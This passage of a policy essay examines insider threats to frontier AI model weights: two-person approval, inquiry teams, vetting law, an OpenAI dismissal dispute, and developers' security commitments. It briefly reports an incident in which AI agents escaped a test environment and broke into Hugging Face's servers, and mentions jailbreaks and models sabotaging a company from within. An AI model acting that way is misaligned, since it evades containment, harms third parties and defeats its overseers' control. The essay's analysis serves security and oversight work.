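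RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought developers could adopt them with little effect on legitimate use, while others called them both ineffective and severely harmful. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows about 1,600 bytes, or around 250 words of plain text, each second. A site serving a popular chatbot would need to send far more. The limit is easier to accept where a developer uses a model internally, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

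No such limit protects know-how, which an employee can carry out in his head.

### The cost to research

Many of these controls would affect researchers' daily work. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives its users full access to the weights, so it would not meet even SL3. Some of RAND's experts insisted that developers must cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to give more people access through restricted interfaces that make copying difficult.

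Thiergart and colleagues would go much further. Their draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher could not try out a line of code on the weights. Somebody would have to test and sign every program first. The draft also bans network connections between enclaves at different sites, which might rule out training one model across several data centres. As a speculative alternative, they mention carrying encrypted storage devices between sites once a day to keep the training synchronised.

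Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It then built prototypes and ran real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. In October it reported that it had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It didn't say how much productivity was lost, and it had put off the matching physical security in favour of other work. Prototypes are a better test of feasibility than a survey of experts, but outsiders can't use the results until Anthropic publishes them.

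Less drastic controls seem to disrupt work less. Anthropic judged that its stricter reviews of code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, but it offered no measurements.

### Emergencies and careless approval

Requiring two people to approve an action can be dangerous in an emergency if only one is available. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where public safety may require an immediate response. For a developer, the need for a second person should probably depend on the action. One person should be able to stop a model, suspend an account or cut a connection, because doing so by mistake wastes time and money but doesn't leak anything. Copying weights, lifting an outbound limit or deleting logs can almost always wait for a second person.

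Many companies also keep an emergency account that bypasses normal approval. An insider may be able to create an emergency to justify using it, especially if they are on the incident response team. Sharp joined the team responding to his own theft. If using the account alerts people outside the response team, and someone else reviews every action afterwards, the insider can still get in but is more likely to be noticed.

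RAND is stricter at SL5, where staff may not break a security rule even to restore a failed system. The ban on recovering lost keys is also risky, because losing a key could mean losing weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Managers who fear this might secretly keep a spare copy, and whoever held it would then be the most powerful insider in the company.

Exceptions also accumulate outside emergencies. In its 2025 account, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Few companies admit this in public, but most probably have the same problem. Administrators tend to know where the exceptions are because they usually set them up.

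Careless approval may be the most common failure, but developers don't normally publish how often their approvers refuse requests. The workload gives some reason to worry. Suppose 200 researchers each make three requests a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every request would then take 50 hours a day, the full-time work of about six people. Spending only 20 seconds on each would take little more than three hours and avoid delays that managers might complain about. A developer that wants careful approval has to keep the number of requests down, perhaps by letting routine work go through restricted interfaces that need no approval.

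The developer can also test its approvers. RAND recommends giving outside testers employee credentials so that they can play the insider. These testers could submit requests with plausible but false justifications and count how many are approved. If approvers accept four out of 20, the rate is roughly the one in five assumed above, and two-person control protects the developer much less than it appears to. The administrators must not know when the test is running, and somebody outside their team should hold the results.

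## Vetting and investigating the security staff

The people who investigate insider threats at a developer normally belong to the security function, so they are badly placed to investigate it. The suspect may be a teammate or their manager. The FBI had this problem in Hanssen's time. It looked for moles mainly after operations had failed, and then mostly at the CIA.

### The proposals after Hanssen

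The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded in 2003 that the FBI's security programme had been "based on trust". The bureau assumed that employees would stay loyal throughout their careers. The inspectors made 21 recommendations, two of which directly address who should investigate the FBI's own counterintelligence staff.

One was a permanent unit at headquarters to find out whether a foreign service had penetrated the FBI. The unit would work out how the FBI had lost each compromised source or operation, and review operations that had become less productive for no apparent reason. A foreign service that learns of an operation can let it continue and feed it harmless material, so the FBI may notice only that the results have become less useful.

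The other was a senior operational post in the Counterespionage Section that executives from the CIA and other agencies would take turns filling. An outsider has fewer friends to protect and less reason to assume that the mole works somewhere else. But the outsider could also be a spy. If the post had existed in 1990, the CIA might have sent Ames, who was then moving into its Counterintelligence Center. An outsider is therefore more useful as a second judge of the evidence than as the only one.

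The inspectors also wanted written rules on when employees who might be suspects must withdraw from a case, and they wanted a body outside the FBI to assess the damage done by any FBI spy.

### What the FBI had done by 2007

Four years later, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found that the FBI had made significant progress on most of the 21 recommendations but had resisted the permanent unit for years. In 2002 the FBI created a unit to oversee espionage cases involving its own staff, but then gave the unit two other programmes to run, which took up much of its attention. The FBI moved those programmes elsewhere only after the inspectors objected again during the follow-up.

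The FBI first brought in a senior CIA officer as a special assistant, a role the inspectors considered essentially one of monitoring. It later placed CIA staff in its operational sections, where they could spot anomalies early. But they had no continuing role once the Counterespionage Section opened an investigation, which is when an impartial view matters most. By the time of the review, the FBI had formally asked the CIA to provide an assistant section chief and the CIA had agreed verbally, but the post was still empty.

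The inspectors' third proposal had made less progress. They wanted one central store of damaging information about employees, open to the people looking for moles. Instead, several offices in three divisions shared this information under an unwritten arrangement that depended on their managers getting along. Much of what reached the mole-hunting unit did so because someone chose to pass it on.

The case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI intelligence analyst in New Jersey, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. He took documents about the Philippines from the bureau's computers and sent them to current and former officials there. Before hiring him in 2004, the FBI obtained a credit report showing heavy debts and a large recent repayment, but decided that this was not pertinent. He also passed a polygraph that included a question about disclosing classified information, although he later admitted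 that he had already been leaking secrets in his previous job at the White House.

On 5 November 2004 an employee saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted in search results on a colleague's screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, and she told the local security officer the same day. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the officer doubted there was a problem because the screen faced the room and he thought nobody would misuse the system so publicly. He never considered checking the audit log.

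The following March, immigration officials called the FBI about Aragoncillo's involvement in an associate's case. The security officer took part in that call too, but didn't connect it with the earlier warning. The Security Division passed the matter on as ordinary misconduct. The FBI finally audited Aragoncillo's searches in July 2005, eight months after his colleague's report, and the mole-hunting unit heard about him the same day. The FBI then moved quickly and arrested him in September.

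The unit had existed throughout those eight months, but nobody had told it anything. An inquiry team that depends on security officers to report suspicions will hear only about the cases the officers take seriously, and is unlikely to hear about the officers themselves.

### An inquiry team at a developer

A developer could set up a small team, perhaps two or three people, to investigate the security function and the administrators. The team would sit outside the security chain of command and report to a committee of independent directors. Reporting to the chief executive would be simpler but would leave nobody to investigate him or his closest colleagues. At Trenchant, an investigator who identified Peter Williams as the thief would have had to report that finding to Williams himself.

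The team's case files need their own storage, with keys that neither the security engineers nor the identity administrators hold. Opening a case must also leave no trace. A developer can give the team permanent read access to a full copy of the logs long before it suspects anybody, which avoids the sort of change in permissions that Nathan Laatsch was watching for. If an investigator has to ask the log administrator for one person's records, the administrator learns who the suspect is and may be that person's friend.

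The team would also need work to do between tips, and it could adapt the FBI unit's task of reviewing operations that had faded for no apparent reason. It could reopen a sample of the alerts that security staff had closed as false alarms, rerun an evaluation that had come out lower than expected, or investigate how a rival had so quickly reproduced an unpublished technique. Most of these cases would have innocent explanations. Rivals, for example, have good researchers of their own.

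Outside investigators, such as a law firm working with a forensic company, would replace the FBI's visiting CIA executive. The FBI's experience suggests they should work on the investigation itself rather than receive briefings about it. The directors should also choose them in advance, because an executive who hires investigators after a theft can pick a firm that depends on him for business. Some cases require the government, because a private firm can't compel a bank to hand over a suspect's records or recruit a source inside a foreign intelligence service, and these kinds of evidence exposed Ames and Hanssen.

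Withdrawal rules are awkward in practice because a manager who is asked to step aside learns that he is a suspect. A developer could automatically exclude everyone who had access to the stolen material, so that an excluded manager would learn nothing new. The first version of the FBI's rule covered anyone with "an interest in the outcome", which the inspectors thought too vague. The bureau changed it to cover people whom supervisors judged to have a close personal relationship with the suspect. At a company where most senior engineers have worked together for years, such a rule might exclude nearly everyone, which is another reason to have outsiders ready.

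The inquiry team could also contain a spy, and so could any team added to watch it. Separating duties is more practical than adding another team. The inquiry team could be allowed to read the logs but not change systems or copy weights, and an outside auditor could receive a record of its searches. A corrupt investigator could still warn an accomplice, but he couldn't steal the model himself or hide his searches.

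Directors may also defer too much to the investigating team. They usually know little about investigations, and a secret team with a theory can be persuasive. After the FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, the inspectors warned its supervisors against deferring too much to the agents on a case. Directors should therefore ask for the evidence against the team's theory as well as the evidence for it.

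### Vetting and its legal limits

Vetting is meant to find risky people earlier than an inquiry team, which investigates after something has gone wrong or looks odd. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI consider checking people with unusually broad access more often and more thoroughly than everyone else. This principle suits a developer's administrators well, but a private company in the United States can't copy everything the FBI did. The table draws on the Inspector General's office for the FBI and on US employment law for developers.

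| Measure | The FBI by 2007 | A private developer |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraphs | 18,384 people liable to periodic and random tests by 2005, up from 550 in 2001 | Almost never, except after a specific loss |
| Financial disclosure | About 10,000 staff filing in 2006, with 19,000 planned by 2008 | May ask, but has few ways to verify the answers |
| Repeat background checks | Every five years, without interviews of neighbours and references unless a concern arises | Allowed, usually with written consent if an outside firm does them |
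| Computer monitoring | Considerably improved; details classified | Wide freedom on company systems, much less on personal devices |

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. Government agencies are exempt, and the government may also test some of its contractors' staff in defence and intelligence work. The main exception for a company is an ongoing investigation into a specific loss, including one caused by industrial espionage or sabotage. The company may then ask an employee to take a polygraph if he had access to the property and the company reasonably suspects him. It has to explain its grounds in writing beforehand. It can't dismiss him solely because of the result or because he refuses, but the evidence that justified the request can count as the additional evidence it needs to dismiss him.

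A developer can't give its administrators random polygraph tests. This probably weakens deterrence somewhat, because the prospect of a test worried Ames a great deal. It weakens detection less, since Ames and Aragoncillo both lied and passed.

Developers can still require financial disclosure, which Hanssen himself identified as a deterrent. The inspectors wanted the FBI's disclosures to cover every account held by an employee and his immediate family, and wanted the FBI to check them for sudden changes in wealth as well as heavy debt. This would work less well at a frontier developer because many of its staff receive shares. A sudden million dollars may be ordinary there, and $50,000 from a foreign service would be easy to miss. Employees also dislike showing their employer a spouse's bank statements, and might reasonably ask who else will see them.

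Credit reports are a weaker substitute. They can show that an administrator is deep in debt, but seldom that somebody has been paying him in cash. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, restricts employers' use of these reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets.

The value of a repeat check depends on what the reviewer knows about the employee. The FBI's security officers had only a questionnaire filled in by the employee to prepare from before each interview. The inspectors wanted the officers to have the personnel and security files too. At a developer, a manager about to renew an administrator's access could likewise see the administrator's earlier security incidents and refused requests, which would be far more useful than another criminal-records search.

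The bans on discrimination matter because suspecting foreigners is an obvious shortcut in vetting. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also bars most employers from favouring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents when hiring or dismissing staff, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. Export rules may require a licence before some foreign nationals can see controlled technology, but they don't entitle a company to reserve all its security jobs for citizens.

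Screening by nationality would have missed Ames, Hanssen and Montes, who were all US citizens. Still, some governments do pressure employees through relatives in their home countries, and a developer can't ignore this. It can ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about foreign contacts and travel. It can also promise help to anyone who reports an approach by a foreign service, because an employee who expects to lose his access for reporting a threat against his parents has a good reason to keep quiet.

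### A worked example: screening 3,000 staff

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 3,000 staff, three of whom are spies. It screens everyone using a method that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of innocent people. On average, the screening will flag 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 spies and 2,997 × 0.02, or about 60, innocent people. Only about one in 26 of the people flagged will be a spy.

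Investigating each of them for 40 hours would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one investigator. The screen would also have only about a 51% chance (0.8³) of catching all three spies, so nearly half the time at least one would pass and could then point to a clean result.

A second check on the people flagged would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. An equally accurate check would then leave about 1.2 innocent people and 1.9 spies still flagged. But the errors often won't be independent. An employee whose family abroad sends him money may fail reviews of both his bank accounts and his foreign contacts for the same innocent reason.

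If the screen were repeated every year and each year's mistakes were independent, it would flag about 290 innocent people at least once over five years. It might never catch a spy who had learned how to beat it.

Screening only the 60 people with the most powerful access would cut the number of innocent people flagged to about one. It would not by itself make a flag more reliable, because the proportion of spies might still be one in 1,000. If foreign services concentrated on those 60 and raised the proportion to one in 100, nearly three in ten flags would be correct. The better argument for checking administrators more closely is that they are more attractive targets and each spy among them could do more harm.

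After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI's leaders rejected random polygraphs because they were concerned about false positives. The concern was reasonable, but it was a stronger argument against punishing people for failing a test than against testing them. In 2002 the bureau set up a programme to manage the risk from employees with unclear or deceptive polygraph results or unusual finances. When a check flags an employee, a developer could put his work under two-person control for a month while an investigator looks into the flag. The employee will still feel accused if his colleagues find out the reason.

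### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's investigation of its own staff. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Nobody has accused them of spying. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, dates the first press report to 1 October.

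Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident it revealed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. METR published its report in late August.

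OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules for handling information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it said the decision followed "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It gave no details of what the three had done.

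The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, as well as separate accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never did. Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

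The three also denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site, concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said current employees had become "afraid to speak".

According to reports later in the month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) gives this account and describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety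 information, and to reply by 13 November. The researchers maintain that they never shared confidential company information outside OpenAI.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, including the privacy of the people involved and the sensitivity of whatever they shared. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. Their three accounts differ, which is consistent with either real, separate violations or a company looking for pretexts.

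A neutral investigator could answer some of these questions. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a record of the request, and the email logs should show whether she opened the executive's messages afterwards. The disappearing messages are harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people leaking secrets use them and 30% of other safety researchers do. Finding them would then only triple the odds that she leaked secrets. Using them might still break a company rule about keeping records, but that is a separate, smaller offence.

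An outside investigator reporting to independent directors could have confirmed or rejected the company's grounds without publishing the sensitive parts. Staff who trusted the directors might then have believed the result.

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo about the company's security. He says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning", according to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a critical commentary. The main official reason for firing him was a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. If his account is correct, OpenAI punished him for the kind of warning that the FBI badly needed in Hanssen's time.

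### Telling a spy from an employee with a warning

A spy and an employee worried about safety can look alike in the logs, because both may read documents outside their normal work, contact outsiders and avoid being noticed. An investigator learns more from who received the information and how much than from these behaviors. A person reporting a dangerous model to a regulator or a contracted auditor needs test results and perhaps some internal messages, but not the model weights or a full description of how to train the next model.

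Concealment is a weaker sign, because an honest employee may hide what he is doing for fear of losing his job. The more a company punishes people for raising concerns, the more its honest critics will act in secret, and the less its investigators can learn from secrecy. Evidence of payment counts heavily against someone, but a lack of it does little to clear him, since Montes spied out of conviction rather than for money.

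A spy can also use a safety concern as cover, much as Nickolas Sharp posed as a whistleblower, so a developer can't exempt everyone who has raised a concern from investigation. It can assign the concern and the investigation to different groups. One group would deal with the concern on its merits, whoever raised it and for whatever reason, because even a thief's warning may be accurate. The other would look only at what the employee had accessed and sent.

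Clear permission in advance would prevent some disputes. If a researcher's job is to talk to an outside evaluator, the company can list in writing what he may share and through which channels. He is then safe if he follows the list, and anything else he sends is clearly a breach. The directors could also require their own approval before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. Managers would find this slow and might resent keeping a person they no longer trusted, but they could suspend his access in the meantime. Whistleblower laws also protect some of these employees, and the company should find out which ones before a case reaches court.

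### The case for trust

The FBI's experience shows the risk of trusting staff, but the CIA had already been harmed by excessive suspicion. James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence staff until 1974, became convinced that the KGB had a mole in the agency. His search never found one, but it damaged the careers of several loyal officers, some of whom Congress later arranged to compensate, and held back work against the Soviet Union for years. Memories of that period help explain why CIA officers in the 1980s were so reluctant to suspect one another.

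Colleagues are also among the best detectors of spies. A subordinate in Rome noticed Ames's missing reports, a fellow DIA employee reported Montes, and Aragoncillo's colleagues complained about his phone calls as well as his searches. Software might have flagged some of this, but it took someone who knew what Aragoncillo's group worked on to see at once that his search was wrong. People are more willing to report such things if they expect security staff to treat the suspect fairly, and many will stay silent if a report is likely to get an innocent friend searched and walked out of the building.

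Suspicion also harms research. A researcher who can't discuss a puzzling result with the team next door may spend weeks repeating that team's mistakes. Skilled staff can leave for a rival that treats them better and take their knowledge with them. A frontier developer with 3,000 employees probably has very few spies, so most of the people harmed by suspicion would be loyal.

These are good arguments against treating staff as suspects, but weaker ones against checking what they do. In the cases of Montes and Aragoncillo, colleagues trusted the security staff enough to report what they had seen, and the security staff let the matter drop. The FBI's failure to review Hanssen's searches did not improve the morale of honest agents either, since hardly any of them would have noticed a review.

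A rule that a second person must be involved whenever anyone copies the weights applies to all staff, so it doesn't single anyone out as a suspect. Searching an employee's phone treats him as a suspect, whatever the company says. A developer with strong controls on its systems will need fewer such searches and can keep them for cases where it already has evidence.

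## What developers and governments have committed to

In May 2025 Anthropic promised to protect its model weights from some of its employees, but declined to promise protection from those best placed to steal them.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Anthropic applies stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, as its models become more dangerous. Under the ASL-3 security standard, the weights should be "highly protected" against most thieves, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and "internal employees", though a footnote narrows which employees this covers.

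In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood on 31 March 2025, Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May and commits Anthropic to mitigating only "basic insider risk", excluding "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 as part of launching its model Claude Opus 4.

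A "sophisticated" insider is anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request access. The term therefore covers an unskilled cluster engineer but not a skilled hacker in the accounts department. The definitions also overlap. A basic insider is someone who does not have access, so an employee who could request it but hasn't fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude such employees. How much the exclusion matters depends on how many employees can request access, and the policy doesn't give a number.

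The change mattered less for spies than for other thieves. Both versions excluded any state programme that targets Anthropic through "insider compromise", so the company had never promised to stop a spy like Ames. The May version also excluded privileged employees who steal for money, for a rival company or from conviction. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, would probably have been in scope in March and out of scope in May.

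Critics objected first to the timing. Anthropic had lowered its standard days before having to meet it, which suggested that it could not meet the old one. There are innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. No public evidence settles the matter, and critics also complained that outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

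They also doubted that the new wording was consistent with the rest of the standard, which still covered attacks by criminal gangs. Gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, so if a privileged employee could steal the weights, a gang that controlled his laptop might be able to as well. Staff could also no longer check their employer's security simply by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights.

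Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its website and gave its reasons at the end of the policy. At the ASL-3 level, its main worry about weapons was that many people would get a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting the model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It judged that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that risk. Its worry about automated AI research was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which would not require theft.

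The argument about weapons depends on the thief keeping the weights to himself or passing them to only a few people. If he published them, anyone with enough chips could run the model without safeguards, which is the mass access Anthropic feared. The argument is stronger for a foreign intelligence service, which has good reasons to keep a stolen model secret. The argument about research does not cover a rival who uses the stolen model to speed up his own work. That was a small danger with the models of May 2025, but critics pointed out that the same standard was supposed to apply until models could speed up AI progress dramatically.

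The footnote came up again when a critic said the standard covered corporate spies at Anthropic's cloud providers. Someone from Anthropic replied that the May update had put such spies out of scope. The critic answered that everybody they had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. If the company is right that the term also includes people at its cloud providers, the exclusion covers many people Anthropic did not hire and cannot dismiss.

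Anthropic's practice went further than its commitment in some respects. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included ending permanent high-privilege access to the weights, setting up an insider threat programme, hiring testers to simulate insider attacks and sweeping its premises for listening devices. By May 2025 it described a working two-person system for access to the weights, which restrains the people the footnote excludes. It also said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats".

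A developer that strengthens its defenses against outside attackers will probably employ more insiders of the kind the standard excludes. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take roughly 5–10% of employees, working on security and related tasks. At a company of 3,000, that would be 150 to 300 people, many of whom would need privileged access to do their jobs.

### What Anthropic promises now

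Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

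Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It covers the most privileged insiders in the recommendations, which apply once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get little help from its systems in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

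Its own plans for that stage are more modest. They include research projects on stronger security, and the central records and AI monitoring of insiders that it hopes to have by January 2027. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it built to a standard that did not cover threats from privileged staff. So the July policy contains no firm promise to stop an administrator from copying the weights.

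There is one exception. If Anthropic develops a model at the automated-research level and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it commits to making a strong argument that the risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations, and to delaying if necessary. An insider at a company in a close race, which is the situation Anthropic describes, gets no benefit from this commitment.

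In February 2026 Anthropic thought it plausible that models would reach this level as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad hardening of its systems against theft and tampering is 1 July 2027. By then it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. It has not published the full list, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvements it leaves until last are the ones that would restrict administrators.

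Anthropic keeps parts of this roadmap from the public, partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections to attackers, but it shows the full version to every full-time employee. This helps staff hold the company to its goals, but it would also be very useful to a planted employee. The company's risk reports create the same conflict, since at least 200 employees receive the unredacted versions. I don't expect Anthropic to resolve this conflict by secrecy alone, because honest staff who know where the gaps are can also complain about them.

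In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype tool that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. A tool like this could expose an insider who had swapped in an altered model, as long as that insider did not also run the tool.

Outside verification remains limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a security report came out on time without anybody testing whether an administrator can bypass the controls. Anthropic must also submit a risk report to outside experts if the report covers models at the automated-research level and leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, approves these reviewers and can request a review at other times. The reviewers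 must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. However, they judge the company's reasoning, and a well-argued description of a control may still be wrong about how the control works.

The reporting rules have improved since 2025, when anonymous reports of non-compliance went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to that officer, and a board member receives any report about the officer's conduct.

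### The other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published comparable frameworks in 2025. The table describes those versions, which the companies may have since strengthened or replaced.

| Company | Document and date | Insiders covered | Controls named | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Basic insiders, through ASL-3; the most privileged only in industry recommendations | Central records, AI monitoring of insiders | Yearly review of procedure; expert review of some risk reports |
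| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Staff in general | Access limited to what each job requires; monitoring | Outside audits of security controls |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level it recommends for each danger | RAND's security levels as benchmarks | Outside experts where the company sees fit |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, February 2025 | Staff outside a small group, for the most dangerous models | Access limited to a core team or a few experts | Outside experts help to identify threats |
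| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not defined by level of access | Security meant to stop a motivated non-state thief | Possible review by outside parties |

Google DeepMind's position is easier to work out than most because it benchmarked its recommendations against RAND's security levels. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommended security roughly in line with SL2, which does not cover insiders. It recommended SL3 and SL4, which do, for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it reserved the stronger protection for a later stage.

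Meta's limit on how many people have access would reduce the chance of a theft by an ordinary researcher, but it would not restrain the few who keep their access. OpenAI's planned outside audits could in principle catch a dishonest administrator if the auditors test the administrators' powers rather than just read the company's account of them. None of these documents can show that a control works, just as the NSA's announcement of two-person control didn't show that it worked.

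### The training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the two main reasons were to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and to improve the model's alignment. He also said the company was not responding to a safety or security incident, or to a credible fear of one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, places the announcement in a longer argument for slowing AI development.

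Delaying pretraining is a sensible way to protect weights, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. It is also easier to limit access from the start than to revoke it later. But the delay does not protect the models Anthropic already has, or the methods its researchers know.

The passage about the delay does not specify whether the higher standard covers privileged staff. Six weeks would be enough time to review who holds which rights, appoint second approvers and hand the logs to another team, but probably not to install new hardware in data centres or vet a new group of administrators.

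The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a response titled *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but has "some serious disagreements" with it, and wants a slowdown of many years, probably with international agreement. This criticism is about the pace of AI, and a short delay could still be worthwhile if it fixed a serious security weakness.

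In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a criticism closer to the insider problem, telling Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". The same article describes a developer moving about 150 product engineers to security work and blocking most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. This block would greatly hinder an ordinary thief but would be much less of an obstacle to an engineer who can change the default.

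Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a law that would include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic has started working with some. They could check on site whether staff follow the two-person control rule, as the Pentagon's auditors did at the NSA. They would also be new insiders, so the company would have to limit and log their access without letting the people they examine decide what they see.

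### Federal measures

So far, the federal government has offered developers more help than rules. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to work with developers against security risks, including insider threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, and that agencies are to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

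Such relationships could bring more warnings like the one the FBI gave Trenchant. But the FBI needs a contact at the company, and at Trenchant the head of the business was the thief. A developer would do better to name a contact among its independent directors as well as one in its security team.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order has little to do with staff. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as covering safety controls on frontier models, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Such an accord depends on companies choosing to comply. Vice President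 JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's role could matter for personnel because the Director of National Intelligence sets the standards for federal security clearances, but it does not show that the force intends to use that power on AI companies.

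### State laws

Three states have gone further and passed laws on frontier developers. The details of New York's law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the account of Illinois's audit rule comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Internal security | Whistleblowers | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
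| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers theft of unreleased weights by insiders | Protects staff who manage the gravest risks | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Indirectly, through a published safety framework | The state's general labour law applies | Not required |
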